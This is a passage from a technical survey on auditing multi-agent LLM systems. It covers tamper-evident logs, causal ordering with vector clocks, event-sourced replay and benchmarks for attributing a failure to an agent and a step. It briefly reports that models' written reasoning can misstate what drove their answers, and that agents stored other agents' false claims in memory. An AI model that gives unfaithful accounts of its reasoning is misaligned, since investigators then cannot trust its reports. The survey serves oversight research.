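3. Which policies can an auditor check mechanically?
4. How much of the chain of responsibility can an auditor recover?
5. What protects the record from changes?
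6. What happens if logs are missing?

A sample card describes Aegis, a program that the card's writers built to check tool calls before they run. Aegis records each call with its arguments, output and policy decision, and protects the entries with hashes and signatures. But according to the card, Aegis recovers only part of the delegation chain and has no built-in remedy for missing logs. In the purchasing case, its record could show that B placed an order but might not show that O had assigned B the task. A buyer comparing two products could see such a gap before an incident, provided the sellers fill in their cards honestly.

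Some methods can partly make up for missing logs. Nian and colleagues describe one that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82–87% of tokens, the small units of text that models process. The method cannot restore a missing tool call or show whether anyone obeyed a policy.

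### Privacy, trade secrets, volume and stated reasons

Full inputs and outputs can contain personal data, which is hard to delete from an append-only log. A firm can instead keep the content in separate encrypted storage and put only its hash in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. This works as long as the audit is cooperative. The software derives all the keys for a batch from a single key, and if a court orders the firm to hand over that key, the auditor can read the whole batch.

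The firm can also make content unreadable by destroying the keys, which leaves the hashes intact. Whether this counts as deletion under data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining fields reveal. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that employers could use the logs to monitor their workers. They want access to be limited to legitimate purposes and each access to be auditable.

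Providers may object that a full log reveals their prompts and methods. B's provider could instead give the firm a hash of B's prompt and show the prompt only to an independent auditor, who would check that the two match. The provider should add random characters to short or predictable content before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who has the hash of a price between 1 and 100 could find the price by hashing every possible price. With only a hash, the firm still cannot look for faults in the prompt itself.

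A basic record of 100,000 events, at 512 bytes each, takes up only about 51 megabytes. Full prompts and documents can be much larger, which is one reason OpenTelemetry recommends storing them elsewhere and keeping references in the trace. Ojewale and colleagues expect systems in constant use to produce millions of entries, so auditors will need software to filter them and flag likely violations.

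The last objection concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning can misstate what led to the answer, as Miles Turpin and others found in a 2023 study that Ojewale and colleagues cite, so it may mislead an investigator who treats it as the explanation. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out and record only the proposed tool call with its arguments as "intent". They add that the reasoning's form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it.

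Leaving a model's reasoning out of the audit trail removes a source of error, but it also deprives investigators of leads. If B's reasoning contains the sentence "nothing has been spent yet", an investigator knows where to look first. A firm that is allowed to keep the reasoning can store it as one more output of the model and check it against the other fields. In this case, the budget version in B's entry would confirm that B had received the outdated figure. Showing that this figure caused the order would require a further test, such as running B again with the correct figure.

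## Putting events in causal order and replaying them

To judge B's order, an investigator must find out what B could have known when it placed it. The budget version in B's log entry shows this for one figure, but agents also learn from messages, files and one another's results. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to tell which events in a network could have influenced which others, and their methods can put the entries of an audit trail in causal order. If the trail is detailed enough, software can also replay a run and rebuild what each agent saw.

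### Why clock times mislead

The agents run on different companies' machines, each with its own clock, so their logs can show events in the wrong sequence. Suppose A's log puts A's order at 10:02:11 and B's log puts B's order at 10:02:14. If A's clock is right and B's is five seconds fast, B ordered at 10:02:09, two seconds before A.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, puts the error of a typical crystal clock at up to one part in a million. Two such clocks can drift five seconds apart in a month if nobody corrects them. Machines correct their clocks by exchanging messages, but they cannot know exactly how long each message took to arrive. Lamport proves that the clocks then stay within about

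*d*(2*κτ* + *ξ*)

of each other. Here *κ* is the clocks' rate error, *τ* the longest time between messages on any link, *ξ* the unpredictable part of a message's delay, and *d* the number of links between the two machines that are furthest apart. For two directly linked machines that exchange messages every minute, with up to 50 milliseconds of unpredictable delay, the bound is just over 50 milliseconds. Almost all of it comes from the network rather than the clocks.

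Perfect clocks could confirm that B ordered three seconds after A, but not whether news of A's order had reached B by then.

A single central log has a similar weakness, because it records entries in the order they arrive. Suppose A asks the ledger for 6 and then tells B, which asks the ledger for the remaining 4. If the network delays A's request until after B's arrives, the log lists the two requests in the wrong order. Lamport uses a case like this to show that a central scheduler cannot reliably serve requests in the order participants made them.

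### Happened-before and logical clocks

Lamport therefore defined an order that does not depend on clocks. Each participant carries out one event after another, and participants exchange messages. An event *a* happened before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if one of these conditions holds:

1. The same participant carried out both, and *a* came first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
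3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, meaning that neither could have influenced the other through the system. Concurrent events may be hours apart.

In the purchasing case, O's assignment happened before both orders, because each agent had received it before ordering. No chain of messages connects the two orders in either direction, so they are concurrent, whatever the clocks showed.

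Software can track this order with counters, which Lamport calls logical clocks. Each participant adds 1 to its counter at every event and attaches the current number to every message. When it receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the attached one. This guarantees that if *a* → *b*, then *a* has the smaller number.

A lower number does not prove that one event happened before another. O's assignment gets the number 1, each agent's receipt of it gets 2, and each order gets 3. Equal numbers prove that neither order happened before the other. But if B had taken one more step before it ordered, such as comparing two quotations, its order would have the number 4. An investigator could not tell from the numbers 3 and 4 whether B had heard of A's order.

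Logical clocks are more useful for agreeing on a sequence. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, all participants can put their requests in the same order, with each request placed after any that could have influenced it. Lamport used this to let participants share a resource without a central scheduler. Each participant must receive messages from all the others, so a single failure can stop the whole system.

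### Vector clocks and the two orders

A vector clock keeps a separate count for every participant. Mattern, in *Logical Time*, gives the rules:

1. Each participant starts with a vector of zeros and adds 1 to its own component at every event.
2. It attaches its current vector to every message.
3. When it receives a message, it also raises each component to the attached value wherever that value is larger.

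The table applies these rules to the purchasing case, with components listed as (O, A, B). One column shows the run as it happened. In the other, A also sends its order to B, and the message arrives before B orders.

| Event | B hears nothing of A's order | A's order reaches B first |
|---|---|---|
| O assigns both parts of the job | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A receives its part | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
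| A orders | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| B receives its part | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| B receives A's order | – | (1, 2, 2) |
| B orders | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 3) |

To compare two events, an investigator compares their vectors component by component. If no component of *u* is larger than the matching component of *v*, and the vectors differ, then *u* < *v*. If each vector is larger somewhere, the events are concurrent. For any two events,

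*a* → *b* if and only if *V*(*a*) < *V*(*b*).

Schwarz and Mattern (1992), in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, prove this by counting. Each component of an event's vector counts the events at one participant that could have influenced it. If *a* → *b*, everything that could have influenced *a* could also have influenced *b*, so none of *b*'s counts can be smaller than *a*'s. Conversely, suppose *a* is A's second event and *b* has a count of at least 2 for A. A sends out the count of 2 only from its second event onwards, so a chain of messages must lead from *a* to *b*.

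In the actual run, (1, 2, 0) is larger in A's component and (1, 0, 2) is larger in B's, so the orders are concurrent. Neither agent could have known of the other's order from anything it had received. B made no mistake with the information it had, and the overspend is a collective error. The investigator should look next at whoever let two agents share a budget without a ledger.

If A's order had reached B first, the vectors would be (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 3), and A's order would have happened before B's. If the message gave the job and the price, B should have calculated that only 4 remained, and an order for 6 would be an ordinary mistake by B. The prices, the total and both validators' verdicts would be the same as before.

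The vector (1, 2, 3) shows that the message reached B's software, but not that it reached the model. The software may have dropped the message to shorten the model's input, which would make the software at fault. B's stored input would show whether the message was included. B can still be at fault when A's component is 0. If B's instructions required it to ask about other orders before spending more than half the budget, B broke them by not asking, even though the two orders were concurrent.

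### A merge that looks careless in the log

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team in which one agent tests a software patch, another scans it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it.

1. The tester reports that the patch has passed the required tests.
2. A further test fails, and the tester sends an update.
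3. While the update is on its way, the committer receives a proposal to merge the patch and accepts it.

A log sorted by sending time lists the failure before the merge, so the committer seems to have ignored it. The vectors would show that the committer had heard only about the pass. The merge is still faulty, but the fault lies in a process that let the committer decide before the tester had finished.

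Bollig uses vector clocks to write rules that an agent's software checks when the agent makes a decision. One such rule lets the committer merge only if the latest test result it has received is a pass for the same version of the patch. Bollig proves that the software evaluates such rules correctly, and a computer has checked the proof of the central theorem. The rule stops a merge based on tests of an older version, but it cannot stop the merge in the example, because it too depends on what the committer has received.

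These checks add little overhead. With four participants, the code-review rule took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The vectors and related data grow with the number of participants. In another of Bollig's tests, they rose from 1.1 kilobytes per message with two participants to 17 kilobytes with 32. According to Mattern, vectors in general cannot be shortened without losing part of the causal order, although software can often save space by sending only the components that have changed.

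The purchasing firm may be unable to make two outside providers attach vectors to their messages, but Schwarz and Mattern describe how to compute the vectors afterwards. If the log links the receipt of each message to the event that sent it, a program can start at B's order, trace back through all the events that led to it, and count them by participant. The work grows in proportion to the number of events. The providers then only have to agree on message identifiers that appear in both companies' logs.

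### Influence through shared files and memory

Many tracing tools record a simpler structure than causal order. For example, the auditing engine in *A²E* (2026) uses OpenTelemetry's spans and links each span to the parent operation that led to it. In the purchasing case, O's span would have two children, one for A's work and one for B's. The tree would show that O started both A and B, but it would have no branch from A to B.

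Suppose A enters its order in the firm's budget file, and B reads the file afterwards. A has sent B no message, so the tree does not change, and vector clocks that count only messages stay at (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). An investigator would conclude that B could not have known of A's order, although B had just read "6 spent".

*Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) calls such a route a hidden channel. In its example, two copies of a factory's control program share a database. One receives a request to start work on a batch, and the other a request to stop. The database processes the requests in that order, but the programs' announcements reach a third machine in reverse, so it incorrectly registers the work as still going on. The messaging system cannot correct the order because it has no record of the link through the database.

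The channel can also lie outside the computers. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. Purchasing agents could similarly influence each other through a supplier's stock. If agent A buys the last cheap pump, agent B finds a higher price without knowing about A.

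Cheriton and Skeen recommend putting version numbers on the shared data. The log entries described earlier already contain these numbers, which show that B read version 1 of the budget, from before A's order. According to *Token Coherence* (2026), version numbers are enough for one shared item, but dependencies across several items may require vector clocks. A file can carry a vector just as a message does. Suppose A's entry leaves (1, 2, 0) on the budget file. When B reads the file, it compares that vector with its own and keeps the larger value in each position. B then orders at (1, 2, 3), as it would if A had sent it a message directly.

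*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files from within the operating system, where a monitor can see reads and writes that the agent's own software does not report. A program in an agent's run leaves a mark on every file it writes, and any program that reads the file takes on the mark. In a controlled test, the marks revealed a causal chain that ran through a file and was missing from the ordinary trace. The monitor slowed the tested workloads by 0.2–3.5%.

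*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific labels, which identify the exchange with the language model that led to an action. A file keeps its label after the agent has stopped, so the label can connect the session that wrote the file with a later session that read it. This matters for agents that keep their long-term memory in files. In the AI Village, for example, agents wrote other agents' false claims into their memories and later relied on them.

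Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often their labels miss a real link or add a false one. A monitor on one machine also cannot follow influence through a database or website that runs elsewhere. The purchasing firm could watch its own computers this way, but not those of B's provider.

### Possible influence and actual cause

Causal order shows which events could have influenced B's purchase, but not which ones did. Suppose A sends B a message about delivery dates, and B then orders goods for 6. The message happened before the purchase, but B might have made the same purchase without it. Cheriton and Skeen call this false causality. It is common among language-model agents, because an agent that reads a long shared conversation before each step has almost every earlier event in its causal past.

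The relation is therefore better at ruling causes out than at establishing them. If no chain leads from one event to another, the first cannot have caused the second, which Mattern compares to having an alibi. This inference is only as reliable as the record. A hidden channel can wrongly clear an agent that had the information, and a label that spreads too freely can cast suspicion on an agent that lacked it.

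Tracing memories back to earlier ones has the same limit. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes an audit that records which earlier memories an agent used to derive each new one, then compares memories that have a flagged "parent" with those that don't. Even if the first group contains more errors, they weren't necessarily inherited, because the tasks behind those memories may have been harder.

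To find out whether a message mattered, an investigator has to change or remove it and see what happens. This requires a way to restore the system to its state just before the message arrived.

### Computing the state from events

Most programs store only the current state, such as a field that reads "12 spent", and write a log on the side. The two can disagree, because a program may change the field without logging the change. Event sourcing makes the append-only list of events the authoritative record and computes the state from it:

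*s<sub>n</sub>* = *f*(*s*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *e<sub>n</sub>*),

where *e<sub>n</sub>* is the *n*th event, *s<sub>n</sub>* is the state after it, and *f* is a fixed rule.

For the budget, the rule adds the price of each order and subtracts the price of each cancelled one. The total starts at 0, A's order raises it to 6, and B's raises it to 12. If the firm then cancels B's order, it adds a cancellation event to the list and leaves B's order there. The total returns to 6, and every change in it can be traced to an event.

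Recomputing the state from the beginning takes longer as the list grows, so software can save a snapshot, a copy of the computed state, at regular intervals. With a snapshot every 1,000 events, it can rebuild any earlier state by loading the last snapshot before that state and applying at most 999 events. The firm should still keep the older events, because an auditor can check a snapshot only by recomputing it.

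An investigator can use the list to rebuild what an agent saw, but has to choose the right events. Suppose B looked up the budget in event 12, A ordered in event 14, and B ordered in event 15. Replaying the first 14 events gives a total of 6, which was the true state when B ordered. But B's information dated from event 12, when the total was 0. The vector (1, 0, 2) on B's order shows that B's view includes O's first event, none of A's events, and B's own events.

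This recovers the information that had reached B's software. The exact text the model received also depends on the program that assembled it, so the investigator needs either the stored input or the same version of that program.

Event sourcing does not by itself prevent an overspend. Without a ledger's check on the total, the software adds both orders to the list and correctly computes a total of 12.

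### Two event-sourced systems for agents

In software projects, *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) removes the agents' permission to change files directly. Instead, an agent proposes a change in a fixed format. A conventional program checks the format and whether the agent may take this kind of action, adds an event to the event log, and makes the change. It then recomputes the list of tasks and their status. To verify a run, the program replays all the events and compares a hash of the resulting task list with the stored hash. Nobody can reopen a finished task, so correcting a defect requires a new task, and the history stays intact.

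In the first of two case studies, a set of coding tools built a simple website in 9 tasks, which produced 49 events. In the second, four agents based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked for about 15 hours on a dashboard for a clinic. They produced 86 events and finished 31 of 50 tasks. Both projects passed the replay check.

The second log shows how much this check can leave out, because all its events concern the task list. Agents claimed a task in 30 events and completed one in another 30. The rest record that a task had become ready, that a phase was complete or, once, that the list had been set up. The log has no events for changes to files, and the hash covers the task list but not the code. A successful replay therefore confirms which agent reported finishing which task, but not that the agents' code fits together. It also doesn't fully explain the task list, since the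 paper counts 31 finished tasks but only 30 completion events.

The printed log entries also do not record which earlier results an agent had read. They record the order in which reports arrived, but that is not enough to reconstruct causal order. The program rejected no output in either project, so the studies do not show how well it stops bad proposals. Dos Santos Filho left methods for handling two agents' conflicting changes to one file for future work, and did not test whether event sourcing improves the software that agents write.

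*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records more of the agents' work. It stores instructions, tool calls, model responses and results as events in one list. Software uses these events to compute a network of objects, such as claims and the documents that support them. Each agent reacts to certain changes in the network, rather than to calls from other agents, and adds new events that may trigger other agents.

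The software stores each model response under a hash of the complete request. During a replay, it runs the surrounding code again, and when the code makes a request with a known hash, it supplies the stored response instead of calling the model. In strict mode, it also compares every new event with the original and stops at the first difference. If a program inserts the current date into B's instructions, a strict replay on a later day fails there because the request has a different hash. Programmers can avoid this by taking the date from the recorded event.

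The system can also fork a run at any event, which copies the history up to that event and continues separately from there. If someone changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. The purchasing firm could fork its run just before B's look-up, change the figure to "6 spent", and see whether B still orders goods for 6.

Nakajima's demonstration examines three companies as possible investments. It produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and every claim in the final reports can be traced to the model call that produced it. The demonstration uses recorded responses from the start instead of a live model. Two runs gave identical logs, which shows that the surrounding software adds no variation.

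Nakajima did not test whether the design makes agents better at their tasks. The paper also leaves open how to order events when several machines write to the list at once, as A's and B's providers would. The system has no snapshots yet, so it has to replay a run of a million events in full.

### Recorded outputs and new runs

"Replay" can mean feeding the recorded outputs back into the system, which reproduces the run exactly and shows what B did. It can also mean sending B's recorded input to the model again, which produces a new output and shows what B might do. A strict replay in Nakajima's system is the first kind. It proves that the recorded responses lead to the recorded result, but not that the model would give those responses again.

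A new run can differ because the software running a language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities the model computes. Developers can set the software to always pick the most likely token, but small rounding differences can still change which token that is. The more calls a run makes, the more likely it is that at least one response will change. If each of the 103 model calls in Nakajima's demonstration had an independent 98% chance of giving the same response again, all 103 responses would match in only about one run in eight.

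Failure to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong. Suppose B misreads a certain quotation 5% of the time. The chance that it reads the quotation correctly in 20 new runs is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%.

If B orders less in one fork with the corrected budget figure, the change may be due to chance. The firm therefore has to repeat the run many times with each figure and compare how often B overspends. This method can also help divide blame among several causes.

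Providers also retire old models, so a dispute over the purchasing job may reach an auditor after the model behind B is no longer available. A newer model may read the quotation correctly, but that reveals little about the old one. If the provider updates a model without changing its name, the investigator may not notice that the new run tests a different model. The recorded outputs remain usable in either case. A firm that expects to need new runs can choose an open-weight model and keep a copy of it and the software that runs it.

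Outside services change as well. By the time of the investigation, the supplier may have raised its prices or withdrawn the quotation. Running B again with live tools could also place a second real order. Investigators can avoid both problems by giving B the recorded tool responses, but only as long as B makes the same requests as before. If B reads in a fork that 4 remain and switches to a cheaper supplier, the log has no response from that supplier. The investigator then has to get today's price from the supplier or make up a plausible response, and B's next action depends partly on that choice.

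## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Before investigators re-run a job with one step changed, they have to decide which step to change, and a run may have a hundred steps. Researchers are therefore trying to automate failure attribution with software, usually a language model given special instructions, that reads the trace of a failed run and selects one agent and one step as the cause.

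### Two definitions of the step at fault

Most studies look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state this formally. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let *τ<sub>i</sub>* be the run that would have followed if the agent at step *i* had acted correctly. The decisive step is then

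*d* = min {*i* : *Z*(*τ<sub>i</sub>*) = 0},

and the decisive agent is the one that acted at step *d*.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's duties into account. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake, the run could still recover until that agent missed it, so they attribute the failure to the later agent.

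The two rules can name different agents. Take the misread quotation again, but suppose that the reviewing agent now receives the original document and works before the order goes out:

1. The supplier quotes 4 for the goods plus 2 for delivery. The reading agent writes "4, delivery included".
2. B drafts an order for 4.
3. The reviewing agent has instructions to compare the draft with the quotation, but it overlooks the delivery charge and approves.
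4. The software sends the order, and the supplier invoices 6.

A correct summary in step 1 would have prevented the overspend, so the reading agent made the decisive error. TraceElephant's rule attributes the failure to the reviewing agent, because the job could still have succeeded until step 3. In the earlier version, where nobody could have repaired the misreading, both rules would attribute the failure to the reading agent.

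The original overspend, in which A and B each order goods for 6, fits neither rule well. The total would have stayed within 10 if O had given each agent its own limit, or if either A or B had spent 4. The earliest possible correction is to O's assignment, simply because it came first. The point of no return is whichever order came second. Both rules assume that agents act one at a time, but these two orders were concurrent, so which one counts as second may depend only on how the log sorted them, and a benchmark that requires a single label would still include one for this run.

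Studies report how often a method identifies the labelled step (step accuracy) and the labelled agent (agent accuracy). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure. An agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

### Who&When and TraceElephant

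Research on the problem started with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The methods tested reached at most 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step. Some did worse than random guessing, and even the reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not accurate enough for practical use.

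The dataset contains 184 runs. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team for the task. The other 58 come from systems that people designed by hand, such as Magentic-One. Traces from the hand-designed systems averaged about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the CaptainAgent teams.

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the input it received. Chen and colleagues judge that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the dataset's cases. For TraceElephant, they collected 220 failed runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a coding agent whose modules they treat as separate agents. They kept every step's full input and a description of the system. The table shows how well GPT-4o identified the responsible agent and step when it could open individual steps of the trace as needed.

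| What GPT-4o could use | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without inputs or system description | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace, with re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out inputs, so a firm that keeps those settings loses more than a third of the accuracy in identifying the step that caused a failure.

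Re-running adds only 3 points. The method selects up to three suspects, changes the input at each suspected step to steer the agent away from its mistake, and checks the next three steps. Chen and colleagues found that many runs still fail after a correction because of the system's design, so the method does not finish the task. The test can therefore show that the agents behave better over those three steps, but not that the run would have succeeded, as the definition of a decisive error requires.

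These results also depend on giving the method the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy on the full trace falls to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. In some systems, early errors are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for errors in the last third, probably because a bad plan causes visible problems only later.

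People also sometimes disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. Three experienced developers labelled the runs, and their agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is full agreement. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. A method could therefore miss some labels that a competent developer working alone would also have missed.

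### Tracing an error through a graph

A model that reads a whole log at once tends to pick out conspicuous slips, which may have done no harm. Several newer methods therefore first work out which steps depended on which. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, do this as follows:

1. A language model lists every suspicious step and gives a reason for each.
2. It draws a graph of the dependencies around these steps. An arrow leads from step *p* to step *q* if *p* came first, *q* would not have happened without *p*, and *p* was enough to make *q* plausible. The model judges the last two conditions itself.
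3. Using the graph, the trace and the correct answer, it names a first suspect.
4. A second model writes a corrected version of the steps. For each step *i*, it joins the corrected steps up to *i* to the original steps after *i* and predicts how that run would end. The software computes a score *S<sub>i</sub>* for how close this ending is to the correct answer, and credits step *i* with the gain *S<sub>i</sub>* − *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub>.
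5. The software starts from the first suspect and follows the arrows in both directions, each time moving to the neighbour with the largest gain. It stops when no neighbour has a positive one.
6. The model chooses the decisive error from the steps collected on the way.

In one run, a team had to find the missing character in a program and answered "k" instead of a backtick. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions in step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked in step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them in step 12. DCFA selected step 12. Correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped, but the run would still have failed, and in such cases Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would help most. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, would instead divide responsibility among all three steps.

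The gains in step 4 are a model's predictions about runs that never took place. The joined traces are also artificial, because the later steps still respond to mistakes the software has removed.

Liao and colleagues published their own method, EMFA, in October 2026. It pays more attention to how an error travels:

1. The software finds the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer. It derives the conditions for success from the task alone.
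2. It divides the run into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. It traces these links back from the visible failure. A language model then goes through the linked steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. Separately, the model looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
4. The model selects up to two suspects from the spreading errors and up to two from the loops.
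5. For each suspect, it judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, and then picks one.

Removing either part of the search lowered step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs. It fell from 50.0% to 33.3% without the search for loops, and to 13.5% without the search for spreading errors.

The next table compares results on Who&When. Wang and colleagues report only step accuracy.

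| Method | Knows the correct answer | Hand-designed: agent | Hand-designed: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log in one prompt | No | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| DCFA with GPT-5 | Yes | – | 24.1% | – | 47.6% |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | – | 22.4% | – | 53.2% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | No | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

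The improvement since 2025 is large, but the gaps between recent methods are small. Liao and colleagues' method beat the best earlier one in their comparison by 3.45 percentage points on the hand-designed systems, or two runs out of 58. They also tried three newer open-weight models, which found the step that caused the failure in 25–29% of the hand-designed runs and about 40% of the others. Their comparison includes no proprietary model newer than GPT-4o, so stronger models may already do better.

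The extra analysis also takes time. On average, the second half of DCFA raised step accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7% but increased the time per run from about 32 seconds to 300. That much added time may be acceptable for a single serious failure, but not for thousands of minor ones.

### Shortcuts to a high score

Some methods score well on a benchmark without finding any errors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent. They replayed each run to find the first database change that made the correct result unreachable. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the correct result.

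Such a run has no decisive action, so the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. A rule that always picks the last step was therefore right in 67–96% of cases without using any of the run's content. The same rule did little better than chance where replay had confirmed a decisive step. These runs had a single agent, so the 11.1% may not apply to teams. But the comparison is easy to repeat, and a buyer can ask how much more accurate a product is than the best rule that uses only a step's position.

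Benchmarks with planted errors offer other shortcuts. One of these benchmarks, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 runs with planted errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026). In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that the logs of one of its systems, a text-game agent, contain no reasoning after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least as well, while GPT-4.1, which was not trained on them, scored 58.8%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost 31–99 points and the untrained ones lost at most 9.

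Planted errors can also be easier to recognise than natural ones. On a benchmark that mixes the two, a simple program that used only the words of the current turn found 50.3% of the errors, the same share as GPT-4.1. The program found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5% respectively. Xu and Gao point out that the share of planted errors can therefore determine which method ranks first.

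The failures in Who&When occurred naturally, and neither DCFA nor EMFA trains on the benchmark's labels, so these shortcuts do not explain their results. However, EMFA contains written rules about whom to hold responsible in recurring situations, such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out. Those rules may match the judgments of this benchmark's annotators better than those of other investigators.

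### Several defensible answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects to labeling each failure with a single agent and step. Suppose a team of agents can answer a question either by searching the web or by writing code. An expert who expected a search may fault the agent that started writing code, while another who accepts both approaches may fault a later step. Each answer follows from a reasonable view of how the team should have worked.

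MP-Bench measures such differences using 289 runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had caused the failure, which took about 346 hours in total. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

The researchers then asked each language model three times which steps caused the failure, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's long runs and 0.79 on CaptainAgent's short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

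Other evidence confirms that single labels are uncertain. The developers who labelled TraceElephant agreed only moderately on which step caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to label 1,496 failed runs. All three models' labels matched for 766 runs, and people had to review 384.

However, experts can disagree without all of their answers being sound. An expert may be alone in marking a step because of a different view of the task, a stricter standard or an oversight. In and colleagues also asked for every step that had caused the failure, which leaves more room for disagreement than asking for the earliest decisive one.

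Their scores also do not show that models would do well at the older task. A ranking earns partial credit when the right step comes second or third, so a score of 0.44 is not comparable with a step accuracy of 30%. The single label is not the only reason for the low scores on Who&When. On TraceElephant, which also has single labels, missing inputs alone lowered scores by 11 points.

Scoring against a single label therefore understates what models can do, but nobody has established by how much. Researchers could find out by scoring the same predictions against both one agreed label and the answers of several experts. Meanwhile, a ranked list of suspects with reasons is more useful to an investigator than one name. Combining models from different companies, as In and colleagues recommend, raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

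### Asking the agents themselves

The agents that did the work might also be able to diagnose a failure, because each has information about its own part. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked every agent to review its own behaviour and that of the others, then vote privately on which agent had caused the failure. They compared the result with the diagnosis of a single outside model that read the whole log.

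The experiments used three models and three sets of failures: 121 runs from Who&When, planted faults in a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic, and planted faults in a stock-trading team of twelve agents. The private votes did better than the outside judge in all nine combinations of model and failure set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The table gives the results for the trading team, along with two variants in which the agents exchanged views before voting.

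| Who makes the diagnosis | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside judge | 53.9% | 33.3% | 40.2% |
| Agents vote independently | 85.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Agents read each other's reports, then vote | 36.3% | 34.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents also question each other, then vote | 66.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

Sharing reports did so much damage because many of them mentioned an odd but harmless feature of the trading data, which was that some financial results had dates in the future. Agents that had read these reports usually kept their own suspect but added the analyst who had used those data, so the analyst got at least as many votes as the real culprit. The same pressure to conform leads agents to adopt one another's errors while they work.

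Independent voting used 5–23 times as many tokens as the outside judge in the two simulated systems. With questioning, the trading team used about 80–110 times as many tokens as the judge, and the results were still worse than those of independent votes.

The comparison may favor the agents. The software that counted their votes named exactly as many culprits as there were faults, while the outside judge's list was scored unchanged. Real investigators would not know the number of faults. Simultaneous faults also remained difficult to trace. In the version where agents questioned each other, the best model identified all the culprits in only 29% of the clinic's runs with two or more faults.

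Self-diagnosis suits a team whose agents all belong to one firm. In a dispute between the purchasing firm and B's provider, B's vote would carry little weight, because the provider writes B's instructions and has an interest in the result. The method also needs each agent's own log, which an outside provider may refuse to share.

### Debugging and blame

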